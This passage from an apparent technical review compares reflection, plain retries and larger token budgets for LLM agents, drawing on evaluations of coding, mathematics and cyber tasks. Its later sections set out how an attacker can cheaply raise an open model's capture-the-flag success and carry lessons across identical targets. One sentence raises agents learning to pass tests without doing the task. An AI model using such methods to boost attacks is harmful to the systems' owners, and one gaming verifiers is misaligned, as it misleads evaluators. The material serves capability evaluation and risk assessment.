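Olausson and colleagues also investigated what limited repair. They took 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong and collected two explanations of each from human programmers and two from GPT-4. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers expressed uncertainty in 7 explanations and GPT-4 in none.

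GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Of these repairs, 33.3 per cent passed when GPT-4 used its own explanations and 52.6 per cent when it used the programmers'. On competition problems, the figures were 3.7 and 14.7 per cent. So GPT-4 could often fix a program once it had a good explanation of the fault, but its own explanations were worst on the hardest problems.

An agent that reflects on a failure can carry a wrong diagnosis into its next attempt, which a plain retry avoids. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task and found that average pass rates rose after reflection for every model, but that the models also repeated their original kind of failure more often than chance would predict. A bare instruction to retry did about as well as two of the three reflective prompts. The third, which asked for an explanation, did better overall, but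 its advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models individually.

In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers let a model answer a problem, made it resume with the word "Wait", and then asked for a new answer. After each round they estimated the success rate from 20 sampled completions. On some problems the rate rose from below 0.05 to nearly 1 within a few rounds, while on others it fell or stayed the same. The paper describes this as probability shifting among competing answers. It also notes that the model may have done further reasoning during reflection, so reflection alone may not have caused the gains.

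Suppose that in the invented task set the notes still help on the hard tasks but mislead the agent on the easy ones, cutting its chance of success per attempt there from 0.5 to 0.2 after the first failure. The average success rate over five reflective attempts then falls from 0.66 to 0.58. That is still above the rate for five plain attempts but slightly below the rate for ten, so if a reflective attempt takes twice the resources of a plain one, the agent would do better without its notes.

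### Less variety among attempts

Independent attempts can differ widely because each starts afresh. A model that has just read its last solution tends to write something similar, even when it hasn't explicitly diagnosed any error. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on competition mathematics and programming. In parallel sampling, the model wrote each solution independently. In sequential sampling, it first saw either its latest solution or all of its earlier ones. Parallel sampling did better for the same number of solutions.

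The researchers tested three possible causes:

- Parallel sampling ends by combining the solutions, with a majority vote in mathematics or by picking the program that passes the most tests. When Gu and colleagues combined the sequential solutions in the same way, the gap sometimes narrowed but did not close. It remained even when a perfect verifier chose the best solution.
- Sequential sampling makes the model read more text. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt made no real difference, however: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google, solved 62.2 per cent of the programming problems without the extra text and 63.2 per cent with the most.
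- Sequential solutions are more alike. On one measure of similarity, where 1 is the maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs scored 0.877 in parallel sampling and 0.963 when it could see its latest program. Gu and colleagues consider this lack of exploration a main cause of the gap.

The models also reasoned much less when given earlier solutions. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions used nearly the same argument and both gave the answer 147, when the correct answer was 735. In mathematics, simply asking a model to answer again worked better than asking it to find problems in the previous response and improve it.

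The comparison held the number of solutions equal, but the sequential runs often produced less text per solution because their reasoning was shorter. Some of the gap might close at an equal token budget. The result with a perfect verifier still matters for any-correct scoring, because it means the sequential runs were less likely to contain any correct answer.

Gu and colleagues gave the sequential models the errors from every test, including the hidden tests that determined the final score. With this feedback, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of the three models, but not for the smallest. They acknowledge that such feedback may not be available in realistic settings.

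### Comparisons without an answer key

When no test or answer key is available, the usual way to choose one answer from several plain attempts is a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers and then revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each school arithmetic problem in the GSM8K test set for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem, and scored 83.0 per cent. A vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2 per cent. With six responses each, debate scored 83.2 per cent and voting 85.3, so the second round of debate added three responses per problem without improving the score.

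Debate differs from an agent's private notes, but *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for Reflexion and Self-Refine, the method of criticism and rewriting described in the last section. Both did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. None of the methods had access to the correct answer. The published version of Reflexion retries only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong, and the smaller model never did, so it never reflected.

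Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested current reasoning models and counted every call towards the budget, including calls to criticise an answer or choose among several. They allowed up to four times the budget of a single answer for each of two methods: revising an answer, and generating three independent answers from which the same model chose one.

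Of 60 competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with a single answer, 48 with revision and 52 by choosing among three answers. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The last two methods had equal caps, but revision cost 9.6 US cents per problem and choosing among three cost 17.6. Qwen3-Next, the only other model tested with revision, solved 31 problems with a single answer and 30 with revision.

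Reflection clearly hurt performance on a set of 160 tasks that involved operating apps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 tasks when it worked straight through and 55 when it reviewed its own progress after every two turns. It could not undo actions it had already taken. The test covered reflection during a single run, with no fresh start after failure, so it provides little evidence about retries in an environment that can be reset.

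The last section's balance of repaired and spoiled answers also yields a condition for revision to pay, which Yang and colleagues set out. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive only if p is less than r/(r + d). The BBEH multiple-choice results in the last section make a good test case. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired about 20 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled about 38 per cent of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at a first score of 34 per cent. Its actual first score was 35 per cent, and revision left it half a point lower. With the same *r* and *d*, a model that started at 10 per cent would gain about 14 points. On hard tasks with low first scores, revision could therefore help even when the model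 has no success signal.

### Where reflection gains most

The case for reflection is strongest on tasks that a model almost never solves from scratch. A model with a 0.02 chance of success per attempt needs 35 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and a model with a 0.001 chance needs 693. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes this argument for methods that work longer on individual answers, because once plain sampling has solved the easy problems, each new one often takes exponentially more computing. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) supports the argument theoretically by deriving separate limits on how many samples parallel and sequential methods need.

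The clearest recent success for reflection comes from *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms that break large problems into smaller ones. Both methods started from the same 972 first attempts, 119 of which failed. One retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119, and one plain retry solved 67. In the notation used above, q_2 was 0.79 with reflection and 0.56 without it. After three attempts, the reflective agents had solved 963 of the 972 cases. Plain retries took ten attempts to reach that total, by which point the reflective agents had solved 970. Reflection's lead therefore shrank from 27 cases after the first retry to 7 after ten attempts.

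Much of that lead came from outside feedback. The reflective agents read a judge's reasons for rejecting their work, while the agents that simply retried started from the original task. When the judge had rejected an attempt's method, 42 of the next 44 reflective attempts passed the method check, compared with 40 of 101 plain ones. Reflection was less useful when the feedback named a defect less directly. GPT-6 Luna, whose solutions mostly fell short on quality, solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without. The experiment also compared the two methods by number of attempts, even though a reflective attempt includes an extra diagnostic step.

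An early lead can also disappear. *VRL-Bench* (2026) retested Reflexion's memory against retries without memory on the HotPotQA trivia questions. The agent with memory was ahead by one or two percentage points on the second, third and fourth trials, but behind by one on the fifth, at 49 per cent against 50. The agent without memory had started at 36 per cent and answered 14 more questions correctly by trying again. In the original Reflexion experiment, plain retries had added no correct answers, so the apparent value of reflection on these questions depends heavily on how well plain retries perform.

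*VRL-Bench* also tested a compromise on AlfWorld, the household game. The agent wrote notes after every failure but saw them on only three-quarters of its next attempts. Averaged over all the trials, its cumulative success was 7.1 points higher than with no notes, with wide uncertainty (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 13.3 points). Sometimes hiding the notes gives the agent a fresh start, which may keep it from repeating a bad idea.

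*Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found that in machine translation, sequential attempts explored possible translations better than parallel ones on a small budget, the reverse of what Gu and colleagues found in mathematics and programming. With a larger budget, sequential attempts could lose accuracy relative to parallel ones. Showing the model only one earlier round instead of all of them improved the results, which offers some support for showing the model less of its earlier work.

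Work on agents also points towards a mixture of methods. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found that parallel attempts could help and that the value of revision depended on knowing when to revise. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance levelled off as sequential runs got longer, while parallel attempts fell short of their potential because the models could not reliably pick out the right result.

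### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

All the formulas so far assume that a success can be recognised. In practice, an agent often retries until a verifier accepts its answer, and the verifier may accept a wrong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that these false acceptances limit accuracy, however many plain attempts the agent makes.

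Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *a* the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If an agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

ap / (ap + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. More attempts raise the chance that the agent ends with an accepted answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

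Stroebl and colleagues give success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the short Python functions of HumanEval. They class 58 per cent of the tasks as easy, with an 87 per cent chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13 per cent chance. The benchmark's tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. On these figures, the agent is right 56 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 72 per cent of the time with unlimited attempts. In the other 28 per cent of cases, it stops with a wrong program that has passed the tests.

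The risk of accepting a wrong answer grows with each rejected attempt, because repeated rejection suggests that the task is hard. On the same figures, after two rejections the next attempt has a 15 per cent chance of producing a right answer and a 21 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that the tests accept. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts, even if compute is unlimited.

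The researchers checked the argument by running programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests against a much larger set. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false successes, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis. For some models, though, false successes increased only slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not explain why.

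Reflection can move this ceiling because it can change *p*. Suppose a verifier for the hard tasks in the invented set accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent makes plain attempts, each with a 0.02 chance of being right, until the verifier accepts one, the accepted answer is right only 29 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the 0.10 chance that reflection provides, the figure would be 69 per cent. More plain attempts cannot close this gap, although they eventually would with a perfect verifier. Reflection could also lower the ceiling if the agent learned from its notes to pass the tests without doing the task, which would raise *f*.

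A similar loss occurs when a model has to choose among finished answers. On 100 programming problems, Yang and colleagues found that GLM-5, an open model, wrote at least one correct program for 88 but submitted a correct one for only 55. In most of the 33 other cases, it failed to name a choice. Selecting the program that passed the most public example tests would have raised the total to 87, using the same programs and less computing.

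Any-correct scoring would credit GLM-5 with all 88, a figure that only a user with a perfect check could count on.

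## Repeated submissions with and without feedback in current models

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a perfect check of its answers helps a model do a task. They let six recent models submit answers repeatedly. The models received a verdict on each answer in half of the runs and only an acknowledgement in the other half.

The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six reason at length before answering, so they already do some of the checking that Reflexion added to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

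### How the runs worked

The models worked on 398 tasks from five benchmarks, none of them about hacking.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Practical jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics, answered with a short program | 12 | 10 million |
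| HealthBench (hard subset) | Medical conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Short-answer questions from many expert fields | 100 | 5 million |

The models could run commands and programs on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, but had no tools on HealthBench or HLE. None of the benchmarks penalised a wrong submission, so the only downside of a bad guess was the tokens it used.

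Each model did ten runs of every task, five with feedback and five without, for nearly 24,000 runs in total. A run could include up to 999 submissions. Once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, so a run could contain far more text than the model can read at once. Models received the same invitation to refine their answer or change approach with and without feedback.

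A run with feedback ended at the first right answer. When the model had submitted at least three answers in a row, a second language model compared the latest ones, and the software stopped the run if they all meant the same thing. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its feedback was the number of points the submission earned. Only a perfect score would have ended a HealthBench run early, and no run achieved one.

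Published scores usually come from much stricter conditions. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 accounts of earlier tests on these benchmarks and on the institute's cyber tasks. In 28 of them, the evaluators did not say how many submissions a model could make. In the other 33, the model was allowed exactly one.

### The gain after the first submission

For each number of submissions *k*, the researchers calculated the share of runs with at least one right answer among the first *k*. The gain is the highest share reached minus the share at the first submission. On HealthBench, they counted a submission as right if it scored at least 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

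| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Average gain | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 4 / 3 |
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 12 / 13 |

Feedback made by far the largest difference on HLE. The models answered about 24 per cent of its questions correctly on the first submission, and ended at about 50 per cent with feedback and 33 per cent without. When McFadyen and colleagues compared runs on the same tasks, feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

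On TerminalBench, the runs with and without feedback both finished at roughly 65 per cent. The gain was 4 points larger with feedback because those runs happened to do slightly worse on their first submission, before the models had received any feedback. Feedback may still have helped the models improve in fewer submissions, since the runs with it made most of their gain within five submissions, compared with fourteen for the runs without it.

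The FrontierMath figures are the least certain. There are only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than 8 points, which is more than the average gain. The problems are also public, so some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

On every benchmark except TerminalBench, between 92 and 100 per cent of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself, before it had used up its token budget. On TerminalBench, about a third of these runs used the whole budget.

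Feedback therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model trying new answers, since a model told that its answer is wrong has no reason to repeat it. Among the runs that eventually succeeded, those with feedback did not reliably take fewer submissions, and on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro they took more.

Some of the HLE gain may be guesswork. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could try each option in turn, but a question with a short exact answer may also have only a few plausible answers. The search on HLE consisted largely of many short attempts. Huang and colleagues' objection to answer keys also applies here. McFadyen and colleagues consider a correctness signal most realistic where checks such as code execution or formal proofs already exist.

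### Right answers that a model may not keep

The gains without feedback are measured with any-correct scoring, which counts a run as correct if any of its submissions is right. The 9.3-point gain on HLE may therefore include runs in which the model submitted a right answer but would not have chosen it as its final one.

McFadyen and colleagues report that scoring only the first or the last submission lowered most results, but they publish no figures for this secondary analysis. The table measures every gain from the score at the first submission, so scoring only that submission removes the whole gain, which is between 5.3 and 12.7 points without feedback. Their finding that results on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall at all can therefore apply only to scoring the last submission.

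On that reading, the models still gained 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro when nobody told them whether they were right, about four-fifths of their gain with feedback. They could run the code they were repairing, which gave them information about their mistakes, much as the self-written tests did in the Reflexion programming experiments. The SWE-Bench Pro result is the study's best evidence of a gain that a user without an answer key would get. On most of the other benchmarks, such a user would gain less than the table shows and could end up with a worse answer than the first.

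A further weakness of the HealthBench gain is that GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, marked the answers. To check its marking, the researchers had two stronger models re-mark a sample, and looked at the answers on which those two roughly agreed. GPT-4o-mini's errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors of this kind cancel out, in defending their results on parallel runs.

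Marking errors would cancel in an average, but the study credited each run with its highest score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one the marker set too high. If a model submitted three equally good answers and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of the three would look about 0.2 better than it was. The real inflation is probably smaller because the errors cluster on particular conversations. Even so, marking noise may account for part of the HealthBench gain, and for part of the apparent tendency to reach a correct answer and then move away from it.

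Wrong answers marked as correct explain almost none of the gain on HLE, because GPT-4o-mini accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. However, it rejected 22 of 184 right answers. In a run with feedback, such a rejection would prompt the model to abandon a correct answer, so the 25.2-point figure may be slightly too low.

### Reflection, fresh starts and longer work

The study cannot show how much of any gain came from reflection. Every run included the same invitation to reconsider. The researchers did not test a condition in which the model had to write a diagnosis of its mistake, or one in which it got another try without being asked to think again. The summaries that replaced older parts of a conversation also recorded what the model had tried. These summaries resemble reflection notes, but the researchers ran no comparison without them.

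McFadyen and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of earlier work from that of fresh tries. They reanalyse the same runs to compare serial and parallel work, either giving a fixed number of tokens to one run or dividing it equally among ten runs that have no memory of each other. A task counts as solved if any of the ten succeeds. The scores below are percentages at each benchmark's full budget.

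| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | about 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7 | 60.6 | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million tokens |

Fresh starts helped a lot on the two benchmarks without tools and only a little on the others. A short attempt at a software repair may run out of tokens before it makes progress, so dividing the budget helps only when each share is large. A HealthBench answer takes so few tokens that ten runs were better at all but the smallest budgets.

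The comparison favours the ten short runs in two ways. First, it pools runs with and without feedback, although an evaluator who can recognise the one success among ten runs could also have given feedback to the single long run. On HLE, a single run with feedback solved about 50 per cent of the tasks, which would reduce the lead of the ten short runs from 19 points to about 11. Second, the token budgets are equal only as upper limits. A long run that stops because the model is repeating itself leaves its remaining tokens unused, whereas with ten short runs the model can start afresh ten times. Each short run could also include several submissions.

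The HLE and HealthBench results still agree with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model explores less when it can see its earlier solutions. But the advantage of fresh starts shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks, and for some models it disappeared. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run at the full budget, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Some of the long run's advantage comes from work before the first submission, so it cannot all count as learning from a failed attempt.

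### Larger budgets and newer models

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached the right answer. This let them calculate what the score would have been with a smaller token budget, without rerunning the test. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though the gain varied widely between models. On HLE, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On the two software benchmarks, the researchers started from the largest budgets in common use. The gain was 1.3 points on TerminalBench, starting from about 7.3 million tokens, and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, starting from about 16 million. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post by the AI Security Institute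 (AISI), reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. An evaluator who uses a small budget would therefore miss substantial gains on software tasks as well.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent. HealthBench fits this, since every model levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. HLE fits less well, because models with no tools or feedback kept improving well beyond the usual budget, although any-correct scoring probably inflates those gains.

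Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues examined three possible reasons for the higher scores. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks, and on most benchmarks they also solved the tasks within their range more consistently. A task counted as within a model's range if the model solved it in at least two runs. Token savings were less regular, with no clear improvement on FrontierMath or HLE. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the institute's cyber tasks, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of individual tasks, depending on the test set.

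The gain from repeated submissions did not grow in the same way. On HLE and TerminalBench it tended to be smaller for newer models, probably because they got more tasks right on the first submission and had fewer left to correct. This trend is weak because it is based on only six models. If it holds, an evaluator who allows only one submission will miss less with each generation on such tasks, while one who sets a low token cap will miss more.

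### Cyber tasks

McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of token budgets also includes runs that the institute had collected on two kinds of cyber task. Ten models attempted a suite of 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

About 8 per cent of AISI's CTF tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by AISI and the security company Irregular, first reported this on a subset of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run with a 50-million-token limit cost about 10 US dollars on average and never more than 60, which most attackers could afford. AISI and Irregular saw the effect mainly in models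 released from November 2025 on, with smaller gains in older ones. They caution that they ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. In McFadyen and colleagues' later data, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models score even higher with more than 100 million.

"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10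 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

A success after 30 million tokens does not necessarily involve recovering from failure, because some attacks take that much work. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens rose with human time according to a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent between five and ten times as many tokens. An hour of human work corresponds to millions of tokens and a week to billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and AISI's estimates of how long a task models can complete rise when it lifts its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens.

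*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), from outside the institute, also finds that security agents succeed more often with larger budgets on Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, though the gains are far from even. As in the institute's analysis, the researchers applied lower budgets retrospectively to completed runs. The extra budget typically allowed longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with fewer tokens than some other models. Gains from a larger budget may therefore differ between attack and defence.

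In all of the institute's cyber runs, the software told the models whether they had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress. The runs therefore don't show what the models could do without a success signal, and McFadyen and colleagues leave the cyber tasks out of their comparison of feedback conditions and their analysis of repeated submissions. The data also don't show how many of the late CTF successes came after a rejected flag and how many came from one long, uninterrupted stretch of work.

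A CTF agent sees whether its commands work, and a flag often has a recognisable format, so the scorer's verdict may help as little as it did on TerminalBench. The verdict would matter more where an agent finds several plausible strings and has to guess which is the flag, because that resembles the short-answer search on HLE. Runs in which the software saves each flag without revealing whether it is correct, and gives credit only for the last one submitted, would test this.

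## Cyber agents that revise their approach under a fixed budget

The study by Wei and colleagues is the closest test so far of what reflection adds to a hacking agent. They gave one model the same CTF tasks with plain retries and with retries that started from advice the model had written after its last failure, and they measured what each method cost. They conclude that retrying with advice works better, but the counts of unsolved tasks in their appendix support a weaker conclusion.

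### The attacker and the budget

Wei and colleagues consider an attacker who can run and modify an open model but has little money. He can afford eight hours on a rented H100 data-centre chip, and those hours cost less than 36 US dollars in total. He has no access to expert help, a stronger model or worked solutions. They exclude this outside help because it would make it hard to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself.

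The fixed budget also has a legal purpose. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a plain-language account of the study, Wei notes that American negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable. He suggests that the range of improvements an attacker can cheaply make may be a better guide to foreseeability than a single test score.

The attacker can spend the money while attacking a target or beforehand, on practice tasks. The five methods differ in when the attacker spends it and in whether they work on a target that nobody can reset.

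| Method | What the attacker changes | When he spends the money | Useful with only one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Number of fresh attempts | During the attack | No |
| More rounds | Length of each attempt | During the attack | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | Advice added to the task description | During the attack | No |
| Self-training | The model's weights | Beforehand | Yes |
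| Workflow refinement | The agent's routine for planning and using tools | Beforehand | Yes |

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model from Alibaba. The main benchmark was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students. The researchers dropped ten unsolvable tasks, kept 54 for practice and used the other 36 as the test. The study's baseline was one attempt of up to 20 rounds per task, with which the agent solved 58 per cent of the test tasks on average.

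### Why hacking suits repeated attempts

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this kind of improvement for three reasons. Success is usually obvious, since correctly deciphered text is readable and an intruder who breaks into a database can see the data. Attackers can also pay for the computing, because ransomware alone brings them more than a billion dollars a year. Finally, many hacking tasks let the attacker restore the target after a failure.

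*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two reasons for an agent to refine its approach on the target itself instead of on practice tasks. Targets differ so much that a technique learned on one may be useless on the next. Each success is also valuable on its own because a working break-in proves that the flaw exists, whereas a software repair still needs careful review after it passes its tests.

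However, failures can be uninformative even when success is easy to detect. Fan and colleagues point out that a failed attack may produce only a dropped connection, or no response at all. An agent that simply retries only needs to know when to stop, but one that reflects must also work out what went wrong, often from very little evidence.

### Advice from the last failed run

Prompt refinement closely resembles Reflexion. After a failure, the software shows the model the record of the run, the reason it ended and any earlier advice. The model writes a short rationale, one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The software adds this advice to the task description, resets the task and restarts the agent. Each retry needs one extra call to the model to write the advice.

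In one published example, an agent has to decipher a short text. The advice is to avoid more brute-force guessing and build better lists of likely keys. On the next attempt, the agent tries a simple letter shift and gets readable text, but submits it in the wrong format and is told the answer is incorrect. It then follows the advice and searches for keys, without success. Finally, it returns to the readable text, corrects the format and solves the task.

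Wei and colleagues present this as an agent succeeding by following its own instructions. Judging by the record, the letter shift and the rejected submission seem to have mattered more, and neither came from those instructions. As with the mug and the desk lamp in the Reflexion experiments, a successful retry after reflection doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

The example also shows how strong the feedback was. The researchers say that the attacker uses only "internal feedback" from the environment, but the flag checker gives the agent oracle feedback by comparing each submission with a stored correct answer. The agent can use this feedback during an attempt as well as at the end, and a real attacker does not always have an equivalent. Long runs of guessing were rare among the failures, however. The agent failed roughly 16 tasks in an average pass through the test, and only about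 one of those ended with it submitting wrong flags until its rounds ran out.

### Refined and plain attempts compared

The usual pass@k estimator does not suit refined attempts, so Wei and colleagues recorded whether the agent had solved each task by a given attempt. The table shows how many of the 36 test tasks remained unsolved on average.

| Attempts so far | Unsolved with refinement | Unsolved with plain retries |
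|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.20 | 15.08 |
| 2 | 11.20 | 11.51 |
| 3 | 9.50 | 10.14 |
| 5 | 8.00 | 8.86 |
| 7 | 7.40 | 7.98 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 6.99 |

The two agents were identical on the first attempt because no advice existed yet, so the difference of about one task in the first row is chance. After that, the agent using refinement solved slightly more tasks than the one using plain retries. The gap peaked at 0.86 of a task after five attempts and shrank to 0.29 after ten. Within ten attempts, the refinement agent solved 59 per cent of the tasks it had failed at first, and the plain-retry agent solved 54 per cent of its own.

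The study's best-known result is that the attacker can improve the agent by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 58 per cent of tasks solved to a little over 81 per cent. Ten refined attempts solve 81.4 per cent of tasks, while ten plain attempts solve 80.6 per cent, a relative improvement of 39 per cent. Nearly all of the gain with ten attempts therefore requires no reflection.

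The types of failure also suggest that refinement adds little to plain retries. Wei and colleagues credit refinement with teaching the agent to use the required output format, because format failures fell from 2.9 tasks to 0.2 over ten attempts. But with plain retries they fell from 2.4 to 0.1. Refinement did more for runs in which the agent repeated itself until time ran out. These fell from 0.9 tasks to 0.6 with refinement and from 0.9 to 0.8 with plain retries, a difference of only 0.2 tasks.

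So far the comparison gives both methods the same number of attempts. The researchers estimate that the full budget covers at most 15 refined attempts or 33 plain ones, so a refined attempt uses a little over twice as much of it. For about the same share of the budget, five refined attempts left 8.0 tasks unsolved and ten plain attempts left 7.0. Allowing for the unlucky start, the two methods are roughly level, with plain retries perhaps slightly ahead.

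Wei and colleagues nevertheless rank refinement first at the full eight hours. If that is right, its advantage must appear after more attempts than these counts cover. The figure for plain repeated attempts is also less certain at that budget, because the pass@k estimator cannot go beyond the number of recorded attempts, 12 per task by default. A value for 33 attempts therefore requires more runs or an extrapolation. The conversion between the two amounts of compute is also rough, because the software skips tasks it has already solved, so later rounds use less compute.

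A similar caution applies to the equal-budget results in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, because their margins of error were too wide to rule out modest benefits from reflection.

### Targets without a second attempt

An attacker can work on a copied file repeatedly without the owner finding out. On the login page from the first section, one failed run may lock the account and alert the owner.

Wei and colleagues assume that an agent gets only one attempt at such "stateful" targets. With k = 1, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, equals *p*, the chance of success on the first attempt. For their agent, that is 58 per cent instead of about 81. Written advice has no value here because there is no next attempt. The agent can still notice mistakes and change course during the run, but it cannot undo an action that has made its position worse.

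An attacker in this position has to raise *p* before he starts or allow a longer run, and the study found smaller gains from these methods:

- Success with a single attempt stopped rising at 40 rounds, which cost 2.5 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). In an example with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent produced the same output from the fifth round to the end.
- Self-training used 33 successful runs on the practice tasks and cost 7.1 GPU-hours in all. The researchers report a better score on the test tasks, but their failure counts show an average of 16.8 unsolved tasks in a single attempt after the shorter training, compared with 16.2 before.
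- Workflow refinement took about 2 GPU-hours per revision. After two revisions, the number of unsolved tasks had fallen from 16.2 to 13.2, which is a gain of about 8 percentage points. Ten plain attempts at a resettable target gained about 23.

Many real targets fall between these extremes. In the study's definition, a target also counts as resettable if many identical copies of it exist. An attacker might get only one attempt at each of a thousand companies, but if they all run the same software, he can carry his notes from one to the next. He can also study a protected system from outside, build an imitation and practise on that. A defender can make a resettable target stateful by counting failures. Wei and colleagues class password guessing against network services as resettable, but they class a login page that locks accounts as stateful.

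Some targets preserve both an attacker's progress and its mistakes, as did the machine used in the tests for *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which kept its state throughout a challenge. The agents redid many steps and rarely saved intermediate results. Some started over several times or repeated commands that had already failed, and most progress came in the first 20 steps. Notes on what they had already done might have helped these agents more than a diagnosis of what went wrong.

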